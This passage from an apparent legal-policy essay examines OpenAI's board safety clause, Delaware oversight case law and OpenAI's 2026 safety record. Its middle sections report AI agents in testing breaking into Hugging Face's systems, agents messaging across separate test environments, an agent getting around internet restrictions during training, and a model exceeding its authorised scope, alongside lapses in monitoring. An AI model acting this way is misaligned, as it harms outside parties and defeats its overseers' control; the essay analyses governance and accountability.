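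The request concerns the Foundation's committee, so it would not directly produce a better record of what the Group's board considered. It would still help, because most of the same people sit on both boards, and the attorneys general could read the documents without owning shares. The most useful records would include the original risk estimates, any later changes to them, and the best argument against the decision. A board could fake these too, but that would take more work and more people, one of whom might object.

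### When the board never considers safety at all

The clause has little effect if safety issues never reach the board. Delaware law deals with this problem through oversight claims, often called Caremark claims after a 1996 decision about a health care company whose employees had made illegal payments to doctors. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system that reports important problems to them, or if they have one but consciously ignore its warnings. Both count as bad faith, so exculpation doesn't protect the directors. Plaintiffs lost nearly all these cases until 2019.

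In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court decided Marchand v. Barnhill, which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015 a listeria outbreak caused by Blue Bell's products killed three people. The company recalled everything it sold, closed its plants, laid off more than a third of its staff and had to accept an investment that diluted its stockholders. A stockholder used section 220 to get the board's minutes, then sued. His complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the minutes showed no discussion of them.

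The lower court dismissed the case because Blue Bell had safety manuals and government inspections. The Supreme Court reversed. Strine, by then chief justice, wrote that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and that the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. Managers' compliance with food regulations did not show that the board had made that effort.

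The Boeing case followed in 2021, after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the claims against the directors. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't discuss it regularly, and that it had no system for receiving employees' safety complaints. It also alleged that after the first crash, the directors treated the reports mainly as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. Zurn also relied on a director's public statements that the board had responded quickly. The complaint gave good reason to think these were false, which suggested the directors knew what they should have done.

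The Boeing and Blue Bell cases both settled, with Boeing's insurers paying $237.5 million, so neither court found after a trial that a director had acted in bad faith. The Boeing stockholders had obtained more than 600,000 pages through section 220, including emails between directors. They would probably get much less under the 2025 amendments.

The two rulings suggest that the Group's board must have its own way of monitoring safety. The board could hardly argue that safety is a side issue when the Group's certificate has a special rule for safety and security. It also could not safely leave the subject to the Foundation's committee, which belongs to a different organisation. A court would want to know what safety information the Group's own directors received, how often they received it, and whether managers had to report serious problems between meetings. The overlap between the boards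 would help only if the directors used what they learned on the committee when they acted for the Group.

The directors could answer that food and aircraft are heavily regulated, while much of what makes an AI model dangerous breaks no law. Delaware courts have generally refused to hold directors liable for misjudging business risks, as in the 2009 Citigroup case about losses on subprime mortgages. This is a serious argument, but it is weaker now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. The clause weakens it further, because a board that ignores safety is neglecting a subject on which its own certificate imposes a duty.

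An oversight claim would avoid some of the problems with a suit over the clause. A stockholder who didn't care about the mission could bring one because an accident had cost the company money, and wouldn't have to prove why the directors made a particular decision. But the claim would fail against a board that received regular safety reports, discussed them and made the wrong choice. It would be strongest after a second incident, if the minutes showed that the directors had learned about the first and done nothing.

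## How the clause has worked since October 2025

OpenAI does not publish its boards' minutes, so outsiders have to judge how the clause has worked from court testimony, the company's announcements and press reports. These sources describe several cautious decisions and some serious lapses but reveal little about what directors considered.

### Kolter's testimony

The best first-hand account comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He testified in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, a federal case in Oakland, California. Elon Musk had accused Sam Altman and his deputy of secretly turning the organisation Musk had funded towards making money.

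Kolter told the court that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026) also reported the two formal requests in The Verge's live coverage of the trial.

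Kolter testified under oath about his own committee, so this is good evidence that it can slow a release in practice. It is much weaker evidence about the clause, because the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. In an interview that Fortune (2025) published just after the restructuring, Kolter said that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential ones. The two requests could therefore have concerned anything from weapons risks to users' mental health.

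Kolter had chaired the committee for more than a year before the restructuring, and the published testimony does not show whether either request came before or after it. If OpenAI delayed both models under the old structure, it did so before the clause existed.

Even if both delays came later, the clause may have had little to do with them. The committee belongs to the Foundation, whose directors owe their duties to the mission regardless of the Group's certificate. The committee's contract with the Group gives it an approval right once it asks for a delay, so the Group's directors could be breaking the contract if they refused. A default PBC board with the same contract would have agreed to the same delays.

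The absence of pushback may mean that the Group put the mission first, or that the committee asked only for delays the company could easily accept. An investor would hardly mind a week's wait for missing test results. An outsider would need to know what each delay cost the company to tell these explanations apart.

The trial did not settle whether the Foundation's oversight works. A nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

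### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had received several warnings. Not For Private Gain assembled most of the following dates from OpenAI's reports and staff presentations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A team at OpenAI notices agents from separate test environments exchanging messages, but does not understand the significance |
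| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

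Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI made the connection, according to KQED.

The most important decisions for the clause are the advice of 27 June and the resumption of 7 July. Both clearly concerned safety and security. The clause puts its duty on the board, but OpenAI has not said that either decision reached its directors. If employees made both decisions without the board, the clause may not have applied directly to either one.

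There is also no public evidence that revenue influenced the decision to resume. The simplest explanation is that staff thought the patch had solved the problem, and a rule about directors' motives cannot prevent an honest mistake. A PBC board under the default rules that knew about the warnings could have halted the evaluations for another month, since a longer halt would have done little harm compared with a breach of another company.

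The stronger criticism concerns spending on monitoring. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for trouble, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A company that decides not to monitor a test saves computing power and staff time. If the board approved skipping the monitoring, the clause would have barred it from considering the benefit to stockholders. If the question never reached the board, the failure was one of oversight, and a stockholder would have to argue that the directors had no proper system for hearing about safety problems. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so it matters who received reports of them.

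Almost nothing is known about the committee's part in these events. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation after the attack, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Kolter's right to see what the Group's directors see would not have alerted him to the warnings if management had not told the directors about them.

### The pauses and the Astra models

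OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its work several times between August and the end of September.

The first announcement concerned the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. After internal tests, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. OpenAI first published that policy in 2023, two years before the clause existed, so OpenAI would have had a reason to slow down even without the clause. A default PBC board could have followed the same policy and defended it to investors as a way to avoid lawsuits and keep customers.

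On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks to strengthen security. It said that it had "incurred great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but did not publish a total. The new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Because that expense will recur, it is better evidence of commitment than the pause. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent. A default board could easily have approved the expense, because it is bad for business, as well as wrong, for a company's agents to break into other companies' systems.

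OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and placed Astra at the framework's critical level on 1 September. Not For Private Gain objects to the order of events. Under the framework, OpenAI is to stop developing a critical model further until safeguards are ready, and to update the framework before any model reaches that level. OpenAI had not published the update, so it was choosing safeguards for Astra as it went along. The clause requires directors to ask whether restarting at that point served the mission, though it does not make the framework binding on them. OpenAI has not said whether or how they answered that question.

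OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations in September, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it made these restrictions because of the danger of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but the clause does not bind it, which suggests that a board can choose a staged release without such a rule. Only OpenAI was pausing some of its work at the time, but it had also had the more serious incident.

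A reported decision about Astra's design may be a better test. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used a technique that makes the model smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Not For Private Gain treats the report as a rumour. If it is true, a default board could have weighed the savings against the loss of monitoring. The Group's board could have counted the savings only if they served the mission, for example by paying for safety research. It could also have counted the benefits to people of a smarter model, so the clause would not necessarily have ruled out the technique.

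OpenAI's broadest pause came in late September, when it said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It did so because an agent had got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. This is the decision in which the clause could most plausibly have mattered, because the cost was open-ended and rivals could keep training. A board without the clause would have had to consider that cost, but it could still have chosen the pause, which its lawyers would probably have recommended after a second escape in three months.

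OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision resembles the invented hospital example, in which a board holds back a finished product because of a danger to others. But a board that cared only about long-run profit might have shelved the model too, because a bank, for example, would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions handling its accounts.

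### The September 2026 audit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the AI policy group Encode, two groups behind Not For Private Gain, published an audit of the restructuring commitments in September 2026. They rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause, a rating they gave on three of the 20 commitments they reviewed. They confirmed that the certificate contains the clause, but said the Hugging Face attack and other incidents call into question whether the Group "is adequately prioritizing safety and security in practice".

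Besides the missed warnings, the audit cites the departure of OpenAI's head of safety systems days before the attack. It argues that the Preparedness Framework is out of date because OpenAI has not revised it since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework does not mention that the committee can halt a release. The audit also criticises the weaker framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with state and European law. For example, the Preparedness Framework provides for outside experts to test models and safeguards, while under the newer document OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

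These are good reasons to doubt OpenAI's safety management, but not direct evidence of a breach. The clause requires directors to consider only the mission, not to give safety adequate priority. A board could sincerely follow that rule and still oversee poor security, or insist on excellent security while caring mostly about the share price. The word "potentially" is therefore important, because a stronger finding would have needed records of what directors discussed. The audit itself criticizes OpenAI for releasing too little information.

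Not For Private Gain is an advocate and opposed the restructuring, but it gave OpenAI credit where it found evidence. It rated the commitment on halting releases "compliant" because of Kolter's testimony, and praised OpenAI for recognising that the Preparedness Framework needed an update.

OpenAI has mostly answered similar criticism by describing its safety work. When California subpoenaed the company, its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that it had strengthened safeguards, continued to review its models' activity, notified affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Earlier in the year, OpenAI disputed another watchdog's claim that releasing GPT-5.3-Codex had broken California's AI safety law. OpenAI did not describe what its directors had considered in either response.

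### Two boards with nine directors in common

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, and the Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes this as the bare minimum.

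The overlap weakens the Foundation's main power. If the Foundation's board voted on removing a Group director for putting profit first, Group directors would hold nine of the 11 votes, and the director in question could be one of them. Not For Private Gain warned in its November 2025 statement that the power to remove directors would be "effectively meaningless" if people on both boards were loyal primarily to the company.

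In law, the overlap between the two boards should do the least damage on safety and security issues. A director who sits on both must serve the mission on the Foundation's board, and on these issues the clause requires her to consider only the mission on the Group's board too. She can therefore apply the same standard in both roles, which she cannot do on pricing. But the same people still hear the same forecasts and the same investors, and only two directors consider these issues without being responsible for the business.

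Many of the shared directors also have business interests of their own. The audit counts six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the energy company Helion.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
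- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer.
- Robin Vince runs BNY, another OpenAI customer.

The Report Card adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and that Altman, D'Angelo and Greg Brockman owned shares in Cerebras.

Some of these ties are more serious than others. Releasing an OpenAI model eight weeks late would barely affect a large bank, but it might quickly affect a company whose product consists of OpenAI's models. The clause forbids directors to consider either interest in a safety decision, but outsiders cannot see whether directors with a large stake have recused themselves. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so by a narrow definition the Group has the independent majority it promised. The audit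 nonetheless rated that commitment "potentially noncompliant" because it found most members of the two boards so entangled with OpenAI's business that this could affect their judgment when the mission and the company's financial interests diverge.

### The committee's staff

The committee had four members when the restructuring closed, all of them part-time directors. Christiano, who knows the subject unusually well, has since joined them, also part-time. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will keep his job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced AI models. He will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

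Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams that evaluate models, build safeguards, research alignment and investigate misuse. The committee reviews their work. If it relies on them for all its information, it has no independent way to check what they leave out.

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the ones it has announced work on grants and general operations. As of September, it had no chief executive. In a contract that OpenAI has not published, the Group promised to give the Foundation the personnel and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff who help the committee oversee the Group. The committee may have unannounced help, but Taylor's testimony in May suggests otherwise. He described the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking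 organization".

The committee can bring an issue within the clause by acting on it, but the shortage of staff makes issues harder to find. A few part-time directors are unlikely to notice that a test team has resumed an evaluation after a server crash unless someone tells them.

### Amoral drift

These conditions are what one would expect from the "amoral drift" argument, which holds that a mission's guardians eventually give in to commercial pressure. Investors, partners and employees can hurt the company by leaving, while the people the mission is supposed to protect have no comparable power. Directors therefore make a series of reasonable concessions while the certificate stays the same.

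OpenAI's finances strongly support the argument. The company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it depends on new funding. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that the company has cut the prices of its latest models to gain ground on Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue was about $17 billion. OpenAI also began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had earlier called advertising an undesirable last resort, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on a Russian technology news site.

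Employees have a lot of money at stake too. Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI to work on safety research and is now its chief futurist, testified at the Musk trial. Lopatto and Field reported that he held millions of dollars' worth of OpenAI shares and had already sold some for more than $10 million. A rule about what directors may consider cannot remove every financial influence if employees with large holdings of company stock write the papers for a safety decision, though Achiam may ignore his own stake entirely when he gives advice.

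The Report Card lists four safety team closures over roughly two years, from Superalignment to Preparedness. These closures are weaker evidence than they look because OpenAI disbanded two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before it adopted the clause. Kolter also testified that other teams had taken over some of those two teams' research. The closure of the Preparedness team is more worrying because, according to the Report Card, it came right before the Hugging Face attack.

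On the other side, OpenAI delayed models at the committee's request, accepted higher training costs and shelved a model while trailing its main competitor. A company that had drifted completely would not have done all of this. A defender of the clause can also point out that the argument is hard to disprove, because its supporters can dismiss any act of caution as good public relations.

That objection has some merit, but the argument does lead to a prediction. If commercial pressure is winning, OpenAI should be cautious when caution helps the business or hurts it little, and less cautious as the harm to the business grows. The autumn of 2026 was a bad time to test this because caution was mostly good for profit too. OpenAI was under investigation and preparing for a stock market listing, and another escape could have driven customers away. A better test would be a long delay that lost OpenAI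 customers when there was no scandal or regulatory scrutiny. The committee's two formal requests might have been such cases, so it matters when they were made and how much business OpenAI lost by them.

The record so far also offers little support for Fried and Reiter's opposite worry, that directors devoted to the mission will ruin investors. Revenue rose by about half in the quarter that included the August and September pauses. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in a March funding round and $1.25 trillion in the round it was completing in November. The pauses may have reduced growth, but investors were still willing to fund the company.

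### Action by the attorneys general

Both attorneys general have started to investigate OpenAI. Bonta opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. Bonta said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing, but he did not mention the memorandum or the clause in that announcement. In November he sued the Foundation and the Group.

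A case about danger to the public is easier to bring than one about the clause, because the state can rely on what the agents did and what OpenAI failed to prevent, without proving what any director was thinking. Investigators may still find evidence of the directors' thinking, because they can demand records that a stockholder might never see.

In Delaware, Jennings's office has also served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, a year after approving the restructuring, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Delaware could take a different route from California because Delaware's attorney general supervises the Foundation's directors on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries. Not For Private Gain reads the agreements as allowing the attorneys general to intervene if the Foundation failed to remove Group directors who undermined the mission,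 or if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. On either ground, they could challenge decisions that the clause covers without a stockholder having to sue.

The attorneys general should also have had earlier opportunities to ask questions, because the agreements require the Group's senior executives to be available to meet them at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. Neither side has said whether they discussed the clause at these meetings, or whether OpenAI told the attorneys general about the agents' behaviour before July.

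### The mission report and the listing papers

The Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC. The first was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared by the September audit, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack and what it did in response. It also asked how much funding and how many staff the committee has, how shared directors handle conflicts between their two roles, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. The memorandum requires none of this, so OpenAI could satisfy it with a report about medical research and grants, which would not help anyone judge the clause.

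Investors may be the first to get a fuller account of the clause. The listing papers OpenAI submitted in June were confidential, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*, so they gave the public no description of it. OpenAI has since postponed the listing until 2027.
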